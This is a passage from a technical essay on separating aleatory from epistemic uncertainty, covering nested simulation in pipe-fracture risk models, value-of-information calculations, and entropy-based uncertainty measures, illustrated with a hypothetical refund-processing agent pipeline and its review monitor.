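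Both findings follow from the mathematics of nested simulation. Let θ stand for the inputs in the outer loop. The pooled probability that the rupture pressure is x or less is

P(pressure ≤ x) = E[P(pressure ≤ x | θ)]

where E is the average over θ. This is the law of total probability, and it holds whichever inputs θ contains. Moving an input between loops changes the order in which the program draws the values, but not how likely each combination is. Only sampling error can then make the pooled results differ.

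*Uncertainty Evaluation in Multi-State Physics Based Aging Assessment of Passive Components* (Guler, Aldemir and Denning, 2014) confirmed this on a related weld model. It compared 10,000 draws in a single loop with 100 outer draws of temperature and, for each temperature, 100 inner draws of residual stress. The average rupture probabilities differed by about 0.00001.

The threshold based on means depends on the labels because they determine which inputs go in the inner loop. Averaging over that loop removes the variation its inputs cause, so only the inputs in the outer loop can make the averages differ. The labels don't affect the total variance, but they determine how much of it appears as variation between averages.

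For example, suppose a weld's rupture pressure is 100 MPa plus two independent, normally distributed terms with standard deviations of 20 and 5 MPa. If the larger term is in the outer loop and the smaller one in the inner loop, the average rupture pressure exceeds 67 MPa with 95% probability. Swapping the terms raises that level to 92 MPa, but doesn't change the weld's strength or the 5th percentile of the pooled pressures, which stays at 66 MPa. An applicant facing a safety test of this kind therefore has an incentive to call the largest source of uncertainty random.

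Unwin and colleagues judged that conclusions from such models are generally unlikely to be robust to relabelling. Analysts who believe the distinction is real and want to keep it need more consistent and defensible grounds for classifying inputs. The 30 MPa figure is specific to one simplified model, in which several inputs were assumed to vary by up to 10% either side of a published value. But the mechanism is general, and the effect will be large whenever a major source of uncertainty could plausibly go in either loop.

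Guler and colleagues still recommend separating the loops, because the epistemic spread indicates how much further research could reduce the uncertainty. But a label can easily shift, even within their paper. They treated residual stress as aleatory in the two-loop simulation, then described the uncertainty about it as "epistemic", in quotation marks, in their conclusion.

### The objection that the bounds mislead

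In *Quantifying the Contribution of Aleatory and Epistemic Uncertainties* (2015), Jyrkama and Pandey argue that readers can mistake the output of a nested simulation for a statement of confidence. The journal article *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) makes the same objection.

Their example is a pipe that leaks once a crack has started and grown through the wall:

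time to leak = T + W/R

T is the time until the crack starts, W is the wall thickness, and R is the crack's growth rate. T varies widely around a typical value of several decades, while growth through the wall takes only about eight months on average. Jyrkama and Pandey assume that the analyst knows the distributions of T and R exactly. The probability of a leak within 60 years is then a fixed number, 0.96, and the only uncertainty about it comes from simulating a finite number of pipes.

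Jyrkama and Pandey then ran the nested simulation in both orders. The upper and lower bounds on the probability of a leak were far apart for much of the pipe's life with T in the outer loop, but close together with R there. Both orders gave the same average, apart from sampling error. Since the probability was a fixed number, neither pair of bounds could measure confidence in it. They call them "sensitivity bounds" because they show how strongly the result depends on the input in the outer loop.

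Jyrkama and Pandey accept nested simulation when the parameters of a distribution are themselves uncertain, for example when limited data leave the shape of T's distribution in doubt. The probability of a leak is then uncertain too, and the outer loop gives real confidence bounds. The objection applies when analysts put ordinary variable inputs in the outer loop. The University of Waterloo paper *Separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* notes that many programs allow this, including xLPR, which estimates the probability of pipe rupture.

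NRC's 2022 guidance still interprets the spread across outer draws as confidence in the estimated frequency, and it allows ordinary inputs in the outer loop. It accepts, though, that classification is "not totally objective" and can change with the model's level of detail. If the label of an important input is in doubt, the guidance suggests changing the label to see how the results change.

NRC's *Preparing Probabilistic Fracture Mechanics Submittals* (2025), a draft revision of a regulatory guide, asks applicants to explain the labels they give important inputs. It also asks for sensitivity studies if the labels lack a strong basis and the result is within a factor of ten of the acceptance limit. NRC (2026) discontinued the draft in June, but the draft's proposed changes concerned other parts of the guide.

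An analyst can use these precautions to expose a fragile result, but not to determine which label is right. Two versions of the refund pipeline suggest a way to decide. In one, 10% of customers write ambiguous messages, and the pipeline gets half of those refunds wrong and all the others right. The shop knows these figures, so it knows its failure rate is 5%. If an analyst put the type of message in the outer loop, the output would appear to show 90% confidence that the failure rate is zero and 10% confidence that it is 50%. Jyrkama and Pandey describe this mistake.

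In the other version, there is a 10% chance that today's policy page is out of date. If it is, half of the day's refunds will be wrong; otherwise, none will be. The simulation would produce the same output, but now the interpretation is correct, because today's failure rate is either zero or 50%. The versions differ because all of the day's runs share one policy page, whereas each customer writes a new message. For a failure rate, then, an unknown belongs in the outer loop if a single value applies to all the runs that the rate describes.

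An unknown but fixed property of one weld passes the same test, which partly justifies NRC's approach. A weld's residual stress can reasonably go in the outer loop when estimating how likely that particular weld is to fail. If the aim is to estimate how many welds of this type will fail, and the stress varies from weld to weld, it belongs in the inner loop.

### Which monitoring rules depend on the labels

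A monitor that uses only the pooled failure probability does not need the labels. The shop in the earlier example is unsure whether its failure rate is 1%, 3% or 10%, and its pooled probability is 3.4%. If a wrong refund costs $120, letting the next refund through without review has an expected cost of $4.08. A $3 review that catches every error is therefore worth paying for, whether the 3.4% reflects ignorance, chance or both.

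A rule that treats the two kinds of uncertainty differently depends on the labels. Suppose the shop stops automatic refunds whenever the 95th percentile of the failure rate's epistemic distribution is above 5%. If the rate is treated as epistemic and sampled in the outer loop, that percentile is 10%, so the refunds stop. If the staff instead decide that the three rates describe three types of customer, who arrive at random in the same proportions, the overall failure rate is 3.4% with no epistemic spread. The refunds then continue, although the pooled probability that the next refund fails is the same in both cases.

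A monitor that searches for information when uncertainty is epistemic and relies on redundancy when it is aleatory should also be sensitive to the labels, provided that they reflect what information it could obtain in time. A label copied from another model, or chosen because it makes the result look better, could make the monitor search for information that does not exist.

The next refund has a 5% chance of being wrong in both the ambiguous-message and outdated-page versions, but the probabilities for many refunds together differ, as they did for the two shops with different beliefs about agent 3's error rate. The chance of at least 30 wrong refunds in a day of 100 is about 10% if the risk comes from a shared policy page, and practically zero if it comes from separate messages. This difference depends on whether the runs share a cause, not on which uncertainty the shop calls epistemic,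 so the simulation has to represent shared causes correctly even if the shop never uses the labels.

In the example of the stale order records, the shop may not know whether errors in different runs share a cause. Its staff can run the simulation once assuming they do and once assuming they don't. If the monitor would take the same action either way, they can leave the question open. Otherwise they should check when past double refunds happened, since errors that cluster in the same busy hours would suggest a shared cause.

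## What more data reduces: the estimate, the spread or the failures

More data about a pipeline may help an operator estimate more accurately how often it fails, tell risky cases from safe ones, or make it fail less often. People describe all three as reducing uncertainty, but a better estimate does not by itself prevent failures such as wrong refunds.

### A sharper estimate of the failure rate

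Suppose the shop thinks its pipeline gets about one refund in ten wrong, but has little evidence. It can express this belief as a beta distribution, a common choice for an unknown proportion. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b). Each further failure adds 1 to a, and each success adds 1 to b. The shop starts with Beta(1, 9), which has a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.09.

Staff then check 90 more runs and find 9 wrong refunds. The belief becomes Beta(10, 90), which has the same mean of 0.10, but its standard deviation falls to about 0.03, a third of what it was. The estimate is more precise, but the next refund is as likely to be wrong as before.

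The variance formula from the working definition shows why. If Y is 1 for a wrong refund and 0 for a right one, and p is the unknown failure rate, it becomes

Var(Y) = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

The first term is epistemic uncertainty about the rate, and the second is aleatory variation between runs at a given rate. After the check, the first fell from about 0.008 to about 0.001 and the second rose from about 0.082 to about 0.089, so the total stayed at 0.09. The 90 runs removed most of the epistemic part, but it had been less than a tenth of the total.

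The mean can change. With 27 failures instead of 9, it would have risen to 0.28, and the shop would have learned that its pipeline had always been worse than it thought.

Precision matters more for plans that cover many refunds. The shop expects 100 of the next 1,000 refunds to be wrong both before and after the check, but the standard deviation of that number falls from about 91 to 31, so the shop can set aside a smaller reserve. A test based on the mean would give the same result both times. Many of the acceptance guidelines for nuclear plants use the mean, as Drouin and colleagues explain.

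A clean record gives an upper bound on the failure rate but doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the failure rate is p and runs are independent, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, a 95% upper bound on the rate. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons, some of whom were claiming no deaths or complications in their own keyhole operations. They give the rule for n above 30. After 300 clean runs the shop's upper bound is 1%, and lowering it to 0.1% would take 3,000.

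The rule of three is unreliable when runs share a cause of failure. In the earlier example, the policy page has a 10% chance of being out of date on any day, and the long-run failure rate is 5%. If days are independent, there is a 73% chance of three clean days in a row. Applying the rule to those 300 clean runs would give an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. But the shop has observed only three independent days, and the exact formula with n = 3 gives an upper bound of 63% on the share of bad days.

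### A variable that separates risky cases from safe ones

Suppose the shop notices that half of its requests concern orders with several similar items. The pipeline gets 18% of those refunds wrong and 2% of the others, for an overall error rate of 10%. A wrong refund costs $100, and a person can review a refund without error for $10.

Before the shop recorded this variable, it had no reason to prefer one policy to another. Paying every refund without review cost an average of $10 per refund in errors, and reviewing every refund cost $10 per refund in staff time. With a flag on the risky orders, the shop can review only those. The average cost falls to $6 per refund ($5 for review and $1 for errors), and wrong refunds drop from 10 in every 100 to 1.

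The flag achieves this even though the difference between the two groups accounts for only about 7% of the variance (0.0064 of 0.09). An analyst who ranked variables by explained variance might have discarded the flag.

Machine-learning researchers describe adding variables as a second way to reduce uncertainty. According to *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating classifiers, more samples reduce epistemic uncertainty, while more features per sample reduce aleatory uncertainty. Under the working definition above, a new variable changes the modelling frame.

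*JUCAL* adds that new features can increase epistemic uncertainty, and can increase aleatory uncertainty for particular subgroups even as the average falls. Both happen here. With 100 past runs, the standard error of the overall failure rate is 3 percentage points. Splitting the runs by the new feature leaves about 50 in the risky group, so the standard error of that group's failure rate is 5.4 points. The outcome's variance in that group is about 0.148, compared with 0.09 across all runs, because an outcome with an 18% chance of failure is harder to predict than one with a 10% chance.

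Searching past runs for such variables also produces false discoveries. If the shop has 100 runs with 10 failures and tries out 20 flags, each set by a coin toss in every run, the chance that at least one flag has the same value in nine or more of the failures is about 35%. The shop should check a promising flag on fresh runs before relying on it.

The variable must also be available in time. *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-modal Data Acquisition* (2025) distinguishes collecting variables during training, to improve a model, from collecting them when the model is in use, to avoid costly mistakes. A monitor needs the variable while the model is in use. A complaint that arrives a week after the payment can help the shop train a better model, but it comes too late to stop that payment.

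### A change to the pipeline

Engineers can also use data to change the pipeline. They might retrain agent 3 on cases that staff have decided, connect agent 2 to the current policy page, or add a step that asks which headphones the customer means. If the change works, later runs fail less often.

If a log records each run's outcome and the date of the policy page it used, engineers may find that the failures cluster on old pages. To correct those decisions, they still need to get the new page and have somebody add it to the index.

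A successful change can leave the shop less certain about its failure rate. Suppose the shop redesigns the pipeline and believes the new rate is about 5%, expressed as Beta(1, 19). The standard deviation is 0.048, compared with 0.03 for the old pipeline, because runs of the old version are only a rough guide to the new one. The shop's best estimate of the failure rate has halved, but its epistemic uncertainty about the rate has grown, so an operator who aimed only for a narrow estimate would have kept the old pipeline.

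### What information is worth

Decision analysts measure the benefit of data by the improvement they expect in a decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer set out the theory in 1961, and Howard developed it in 1966. Jackson, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, give the standard formulas. Let θ be whatever the decision maker does not know, and let U(a, θ) be the benefit of action a if the truth is θ. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is

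EVPI = E[max_a U(a, θ)] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

In the first term the decision maker learns θ and then picks the best action. In the second, the decision maker picks the action that is best on average, given present knowledge. Real data are usually imperfect. If Z is the result of a particular study or question, the expected value of sample information (EVSI) is

EVSI = E_Z[max_a E[U(a, θ) | Z]] − max_a E[U(a, θ)]

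EVSI is never negative and never exceeds EVPI, so an analyst who finds that EVPI is below the cost of a study can reject the study without calculating EVSI. *Expected Value of Sample Information Calculations for Risk Prediction Model Validation* applies the same formulas to choosing how many patients to recruit when testing a medical risk score. A team could use them to decide how many agent runs to check before trusting its monitor. *Using social values in the prioritization of research* lists ways ecologists use EVPI, including to decide when to stop monitoring and act.

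The examples here assume a shop that cares only about average cost, so the formulas give a value in dollars. For someone who dislikes risk, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* explains two competing definitions. Raiffa and Schlaifer define the value of information as the gain in expected utility, and Howard defines it as the most that the person should pay for the information.

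Suppose there is a 20% chance that agent 1 has picked the wrong pair for the customer with two pairs of headphones. A wrong refund costs $100, a review costs $10 and is always right, and a clarifying question costs $2 in delay and annoyance.

| What the monitor does | Expected cost |
|---|---|
| Pays at once | 0.2 × $100 = $20 |
| Sends the case to review | $10 |
| Asks, and the reply settles the matter | $2 |
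| Asks, learns nothing useful, then sends the case to review | $2 + $10 = $12 |

Without further information, the best choice is review, which costs $10. Knowing which pair the customer meant would reduce that cost to zero, so perfect information is worth $10. A question that provides it for $2 leaves the shop $8 better off. If the 20% instead came from agent 3's erratic judgement of jackets without tags, the customer's reply would not reduce it, and the shop would waste the $2.

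Most questions fall between these cases. If the reply resolves the uncertainty with probability s and otherwise adds no information, the question is worth $10 × s. Asking costs $2, so the monitor should ask if s is above one in five. A reply can also be worth having even if it might be wrong. Suppose customers name the right pair nine times out of ten. If the customer agrees with agent 1, which happens 74% of the time, the chance of error drops to 2.7% and the monitor can pay. If the customer disagrees, the monitor should send the case to review. Across both outcomes, the expected cost is $4.60 plus the $2 for asking, which is $3.40 less than going straight to review.

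Jackson and colleagues show that if the only aim is to estimate a quantity Y, with squared error as the penalty, then learning a fact W is worth Var(Y) − E[Var(Y | W)]. The working definition measures epistemic uncertainty by the same quantity, so it gives the value of information for someone who only has to report an estimate. A monitor has to choose an action, and the same reduction in variance may be worth a lot or nothing for that choice.

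Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, would drop the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" and start from the decision. They measure uncertainty as the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance when the loss is squared error, and the entropy when it is a logarithmic score. For the refund monitor, it is the smaller of $100 × p and $10. Because a reliable reviewer is available, it stops rising once p reaches 10%, so a 50% chance of error costs the shop no more than a 20% chance.

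The reducible part of the uncertainty is then how much new data should lower this loss. It depends on the loss, how the system learns and how the data are chosen. If the system updates its beliefs by Bayes' theorem, the expected reduction equals the value of sample information. The proposal is a persuasive account of what a monitor should calculate, but the labels are still useful. When a failure is known to come from random variation between runs, the monitor can skip the calculation for every question and search that could not affect it.

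### Reducible uncertainty that is worth nothing

If the customer had ordered two identical pairs at $40 each, "the headphones" would be just as ambiguous. A reply would remove all the uncertainty, but the refund would be $40 either way. The question would be worth nothing, so asking it would lose $2.

In a public-health example, Jackson and colleagues use a model that predicts that halving traffic pollution would avert about 375 strokes a year in the population they modelled, with a 95% interval of roughly 120 to 800. They suppose a government will adopt the policy only if the expected number of strokes averted is above 500. On current knowledge it would decline, so research helps only if the true figure turns out to be over 500. If the threshold were 2,000, the interval would be just as wide, but research would be almost worthless.

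The value of the shop's 90 extra runs also depends on the decision they inform. Before checking them, the shop's belief about its failure rate is Beta(1, 9), and it must decide whether to review every refund or none. At $10 per review, the average failure rate of 10% is the break-even point, so the decision could go either way. Knowing the true rate would be worth $3.49 per later refund, and the 90 runs would provide $3.30 of that on average. At $40 per review, knowing the true rate would be worth only about 6 cents, because the shop thinks there is only a 1% chance that the rate exceeds 40%. If the law required the shop to review every refund, knowing the rate would be worth nothing for this decision. The 90 runs would improve the estimate equally in all three situations.

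In this example, a sharper estimate can also help prevent failures. If the runs showed a failure rate of 28%, the shop would start reviewing everything, and the review would stop the wrong refunds.

According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), an answer to a question has no positive information value if it does not change the agent's belief, its authorization or the value of its later actions. A customer's reply of "yes, refund that pair" may not change what the monitor believes, but it may authorize a payment that the monitor could not otherwise make.

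Lin and colleagues make a similar point about monitoring in general. They argue that what matters most during a run is whether intervening now would change the outcome, which can't be determined from the probability of failure. A run that has a 60% chance of failure and can't be rescued may deserve less attention than one that has a 10% chance of failure and could be put right by asking a single question.

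Some benchmarks nevertheless reward questions without regard to their effect. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) had agents give two numbers at each step, one for their confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the user's request seemed. The agent asked for clarification when the incompleteness score passed a threshold. In a set of simulated household tasks, half of which lacked a necessary detail, this method's F1 score for detecting incomplete requests was 73% higher than that of a single confidence score, averaged across five models. F1 combines the share of questions that were justified with the share of incomplete requests that the agent caught. The two numbers are a practical way to tell a gap in the request from a difficult action. But a question counts as justified whenever the request is incomplete, so an agent that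 asked which of two identical pairs had broken would score a success.

A cheap correction afterwards can also make a question unnecessary. If customers reported every mistake and the shop could fix each one for $5, paying at once would cost $1 on average, less than the $2 question. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this possibility into an assistant called REVOIR. When simulated users could correct its answers, REVOIR often calculated that asking first had no advantage over answering and waiting for a correction. Refund mistakes are harder to correct this way, because a customer who receives $120 for a $40 pair of headphones has little reason to report it.

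### Where the probabilities come from

To use these formulas during a run, a monitor needs probabilities for what the customer might mean and how she might answer. Recent systems get them from the language model itself. In *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026), the model assigns probabilities to the user's possible goals and simulates replies to several candidate questions. The agent subtracts a penalty for asking from each question's expected gain, then asks the question with the largest net gain. It acts as soon as no question has a positive net gain.

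The experiments compared this method with several others, including agents that ask until their confidence passes a threshold. They covered guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, at different costs per question. The method matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions, without any tuning of its own. The experiments used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both released in 2025, so the results are weak evidence of how large the advantage would be with current models.

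REVOIR works in a similar way. In household planning tasks, it satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, while asking about a fifth as many questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested a rule that picks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. REVOIR did better, as the theory predicts, because a question can greatly reduce uncertainty about things that don't affect the task. Ordinary reasoning models asked fewer questions as their reasoning effort increased. In these experiments another language model played the user, and real customers may be less patient or less clear.

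This calculation undervalues information most when the model is confidently wrong. Suppose agent 3 has read the old policy page and puts the chance of error at 0.1%. The expected loss is then 10 cents, so a $2 check looks wasteful. If records show that 20% of similar refunds turn out wrong, the same check is worth $8 after its cost, provided it settles the matter. Bickford Smith and colleagues warn more generally that forecasts of how much new data will help usually rely on data simulated from the current model, which may be wrong. They tested a popular forecast of this kind on very simple models for which they could work out the true answer. With few observations, the forecast could be far from the long-run reduction in uncertainty, but it improved as observations accumulated.

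Oh and colleagues propose a rule with the same weakness. Under this rule, an agent's uncertainty falls when it consults a user or tool and the result is factual or consistent with stored data. Otherwise, the uncertainty carries over to the next step. If the monitor checks only for consistency with the index, the old policy page passes, and the agent's measured uncertainty falls just before it makes a mistake.

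A shop can protect itself by taking its probabilities from past outcomes instead of from the agent's own confidence. The monitor can then enter the sharper estimate of the failure rate into the calculation. It should use the mean, not a cautious upper bound. After 25 clean runs, for example, the 95% upper bound is about 11%, and a monitor using it would send every refund to a $10 review. A shop that began with Beta(1, 9) would now have a mean of 2.9%, so each review would prevent an expected loss of only $2.90. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that upper bounds can backfire in this way when analysts use them in later decisions, and advises that it is "better to be candid than conservative".

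### Predictions for agent pipelines

If the separation holds for agent pipelines, several testable predictions follow. An operator can test most of them by randomly assigning remedies to comparable runs and counting failures. The second and third matter most for a monitor, because if a majority vote fixed missing facts as well as asking a question did, there would be little point in working out which kind of uncertainty caused a low score.

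1. Checking more runs of an unchanged pipeline narrows the estimate of its failure rate but does not lower the rate. If the runs are independent, four times as many runs halve the standard error.

2. Failures caused by a fact that the pipeline could obtain in time, such as which headphones the customer means, become rarer when it obtains that fact. Repeating the run on the same input and taking the majority decision has little effect on them.

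3. Failures caused by decisions that vary between runs on the same input become rarer with a majority vote, provided that the pipeline is right more often than wrong on that input. Giving the agent another copy of what it already has does not reduce them.

4. Recording a new variable lowers the number of failures only if its value is known before the action, if failure rates still differ between its values in fresh runs, and if the monitor treats those values differently.

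5. A clarifying question prevents failures only in runs where at least one possible answer would change what the pipeline does. Operators can check this by having the agent write down, before it asks, what it would do after each answer.

6. A monitor that weighs the value of information does better than one with a single confidence threshold when the cost of errors, or the chance of a useful answer, varies from case to case. When both are constant and the confidence scores are calibrated, a well-chosen threshold does equally well.

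7. A clean record from runs that share one condition, such as one version of the policy, understates the risk under other conditions. When conditions change, failure rates exceed the rule-of-three bound more often than its 95% confidence level would suggest.

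## Separating the two kinds in one model's output

These predictions are useful only if an operator can tell which kind of uncertainty led to a failure, and a failure rate does not show that. Suppose two refund systems each fail on 10% of runs. In system A, every request has a 10% chance of failing each time the system handles it. In system B, 10% of requests always fail and the rest never do.

### Variation within and between inputs

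Let Y be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let p(x) be the chance that a run on input x fails. By the law of total variance,

Var(Y) = E[p(X)(1 − p(X))] + Var(p(X))

The first term measures how much results vary when a system handles the same input repeatedly. The second measures how much the chance of failure, p(x), varies from one input to another. The total variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for both systems. In A, p(x) is 0.1 for every request, so all of the variance comes from differences between runs on the same input. In B, p(x) is either 0 or 1, so all of it comes from differences between inputs.

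An operator who runs each request once will see the same failure rate in both systems. Running each of 1,000 past requests twice would distinguish them, because about 10 requests would fail both times in A and about 100 in B. If repeated runs of a request are independent, the between-input variance is the share of requests that fail twice minus the square of the failure rate. A system with the same 10% failure rate in which 40 requests failed twice would have a variance of 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03 between inputs and 0.06 within them.

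Taking the majority decision of three runs cuts A's failure rate to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028 but leaves B's at 0.10. Variation within inputs does not guarantee that voting will help. If a fifth of requests failed half the time and the rest never failed, the overall failure rate would be 10%, and 0.05 of the variance would lie within inputs. A majority of three would still be wrong half the time on that fifth, so the overall rate would stay at 10%.

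It is tempting to call the variation within inputs aleatory and the variation between inputs epistemic. Neither label is reliable.

Some within-input variation comes from how the program picks the model's output, which engineers can change. Suppose system A makes a single decision per request and gives the right one a probability of 90%. If the program always took the most probable decision instead of drawing one at random, A would never fail. Fixing the random seed, as in the jacket example, could instead turn A into B, with the same tenth of requests failing every time. Within-input variation can also come from missing knowledge, since a model that lacks a fact may give a different answer on each run.

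Variation between inputs can come from ambiguity. Suppose agent 1 picks the more expensive pair whenever a customer writes "the headphones". Rerunning a case gives the same result every time, so the failures show up only as differences between cases. But more training on headphones or refunds would not reveal which pair this customer means. If the agent has only her message to go on, the uncertainty is aleatory.

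### Entropy and disagreement between models

Calculating the variance split requires someone to check outcomes. Machine-learning researchers more often split the uncertainty in a model's predictions for a single input, which requires no outcomes. They measure it with entropy:

H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

Here Y is the output rather than the success or failure of the run. Entropy is 0 bits when one output is certain and 1 bit when two outputs are equally likely.

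Suppose that the training data leave several settings of the model's parameters θ plausible, with a probability for each. Every setting makes its own prediction p(y | θ), and their average is p(y). The expected divergence of the individual predictions from the average is

I(Y; θ) = E_θ[Σ p(y | θ) log₂ (p(y | θ) / p(y))]

This quantity is the mutual information between output and parameters. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives two sums. The sum with log₂ p(y | θ) averages to minus the expected entropy of the individual predictions. In the other, averaging p(y | θ) over the settings gives p(y), which leaves the entropy of the average prediction. Rearranging,

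H(Y) = E_θ[H(Y | θ)] + I(Y; θ)

Total predictive entropy is therefore expected entropy plus mutual information. Researchers usually interpret the expected entropy as aleatory, because it would remain, on average, even for someone who learned the correct parameters. The mutual information is usually considered epistemic, since it measures how much predictions differ across plausible parameter values. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) describes this entropy-based approach as arguably the most common in machine learning.

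For example, two equally plausible versions of agent 3 might both assign a 50% probability to a refund. The total entropy is then 1 bit, all of it expected entropy. If one version instead assigns 90% and the other 10%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit. But each version's entropy is only 0.47 bits, so the remaining 0.53 bits are mutual information. The operator needs each version's prediction to distinguish these cases, because the average is the same in both.

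### Why one checkpoint hides missing knowledge

A provider normally deploys a single trained set of parameters, called a checkpoint. With only one θ, there are no other predictions to compare, so the mutual information is zero regardless of how much the model has learned. *Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) makes this point for any learner with a single predictive distribution. Lin and colleagues observe that, for language models, the formula then counts all the uncertainty as aleatory, including uncertainty that comes from missing knowledge.

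Suppose a model has no information about the shop's return period. If it assigns equal probability to 30 days and 60 days, the formula gives 1 bit of aleatory uncertainty. If it assigns 99% probability to 60 days, the formula gives 0.08 bits of aleatory uncertainty and no epistemic uncertainty. A well-informed model would produce the same figures if the period were 60 days. Repeated runs would nearly always agree in both cases, so they wouldn't distinguish the uninformed model from the informed one either. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* argues that most current methods have this weakness because they measure how consistent a model's outputs are rather than whether they are correct.

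A single checkpoint has zero mutual information by definition, but it can still indicate a lack of knowledge in ways the entropy formula does not measure, such as declining to answer.

### Objections to the entropy measures

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that, even with several sets of parameters, the aleatory term depends on what the learner does not know. For a learner that has seen no tosses and finds every bias of a coin equally plausible, the formula gives 0.72 bits of aleatory and 0.28 bits of epistemic uncertainty. The learner has no evidence for the 0.72 figure, and the actual coin's entropy could be anything from 0 to 1 bit.

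They also question whether the two kinds should add up to the total. They argue that total and epistemic uncertainty should both be at their maximum before any data arrive. If both have the same maximum and the two kinds add up to the total, aleatory uncertainty must be zero at that point, even for a fair coin. They suggest that subtracting the epistemic part from the total gives at best a lower bound on the aleatory part.

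Another objection is that mutual information changes when a range of plausible biases shifts but keeps the same width. If the bias is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.7, the mutual information is 0.04 bits, but if the range is 0.6 to 1, it is 0.07 bits. Wimmer and colleagues expect a measure of ignorance to be the same for both ranges. A defender can reply that mutual information measures how much knowing the parameters would help predict the next outcome, which can reasonably depend on where the range lies.

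Their results with image classifiers are harder to dismiss. They increased the training set from 1% to 100% of the available images. This did not change how noisy the images were, so they expected the aleatory estimate to rise toward a constant. In three of four cases it started high and fell instead. The split between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty also depended on the method. For kinds of shapes absent from the training data, a method that approximates uncertainty around one trained network attributed almost all the extra uncertainty to the epistemic part, while an ensemble of separately trained networks divided it between the two.

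The formula also fits runtime monitoring poorly, because its epistemic term concerns what someone would gain from learning the correct parameters, which no monitor can do during a run. A monitor can obtain a customer's reply or a newer policy page, but how useful those facts are may have little to do with disagreement about parameters.

### Several versions of one model

The most direct way to make the mutual information nonzero is to create several versions of the model. Training several LLMs from scratch is expensive, so engineers often train adapters, small sets of extra weights that modify a fixed base model. *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery* (2026) describes a typical calculation, which scores every output with all the adapters, takes the entropy of their average prediction, and subtracts the average of their individual entropies. The difference measures how much the adapters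 disagree.

Disagreement reveals missing knowledge only where the versions differ. If the base model learned the shop's old policy and no adapter changed it, every version will predict 60 days and the measured epistemic uncertainty will be close to zero. Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, call the epistemic uncertainty that an ensemble misses "invisible". They measure a model's average prediction error as log loss and treat the part above the irreducible minimum as epistemic. Combining the predictions of several models removes the visible part of this excess error. The rest is invisible to the ensemble and includes every mistake that all the models share.

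Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both parts in several families of open-weight models and in small models they trained themselves. Both parts shrank as the models grew, but the visible part shrank more slowly. With exponents near the average of their fits, a tenfold increase in size would reduce the visible part by about 29% and the invisible part by about 44%. Ensembles of larger models would therefore reveal a larger share of the missing knowledge. That share is uncertain because it depends on an estimate of the irreducible error.

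This trend does little to help operators who use adapters, because models that share most of their training make similar mistakes. In experiments on the small models, pairs that shared the first half of their training disagreed about 63% less than independently trained models. Extrapolating the fitted curve to pairs that share 90% of their training gives a reduction of about 82%. Adapters trained on a late checkpoint disagreed only a quarter to a half as much as pairs that continued full training from the same point. Other researchers have reported good diversity among adapters in classification tasks, but they compared the adapters with separately fine-tuned copies of one base model, not with independently trained models. An operator can treat disagreement among adapters as a warning, but should not treat agreement as evidence that the model has learned the relevant facts.

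### Several readings of one request

An operator who cannot change the model can change its input. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, had a language model write several clarifications of a question, each settling its meaning in a different way. They then collected answers to every clarified version. With C for the clarification, the total splits into

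H(Y | x) = I(Y; C | x) + E_C[H(Y | x, C)]

The equation has the same form as before, but the labels are swapped. The mutual information now measures how much the answers differ between readings. Hou and colleagues attribute this difference to ambiguity and call it aleatory. They assume that ambiguity is the only source of aleatory uncertainty, so they treat the remainder as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. They acknowledge that this departs from the usual definition.

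Suppose the two readings of "the headphones" are equally likely and lead to refunds of $40 and $120. The method then reports 1 bit of ambiguity and no remainder. The jacket request has only one reading, so clarifying it changes nothing. The method puts the 0.88 bits of entropy from agent 3's 70/30 split in the remainder, although random choice between runs produced the split. In effect, the method separates ambiguity from all other uncertainty.

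In the original experiments, which used GPT-3.5 on 200 questions, the ambiguity score distinguished ambiguous questions from clear ones with an AUROC of 0.717. The alternatives scored between 0.536 and 0.554. Using clarifications from the dataset's annotations raised the AUROC to 0.898, which suggests that the main difficulty was finding the right interpretations of the questions.

*From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) retested newer models and found similar limits. On the same kind of question, the AUROC was 0.720 with Claude Sonnet 4.5 but about 0.64 with two open-weight models. On ambiguous requests for database queries, it was between 0.56 and 0.59 for all three models.

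Nahum and colleagues also tested whether gaps in the model's knowledge affect the ambiguity score. They kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. A score that measured only ambiguity would have stayed the same, but on one dataset the AUROC differed by up to 0.042 between a larger and a smaller model of the same family. They describe two ways missing knowledge can affect the score. A model that lacks facts may give the same guess for different readings, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same reading differently, which looks like ambiguity.

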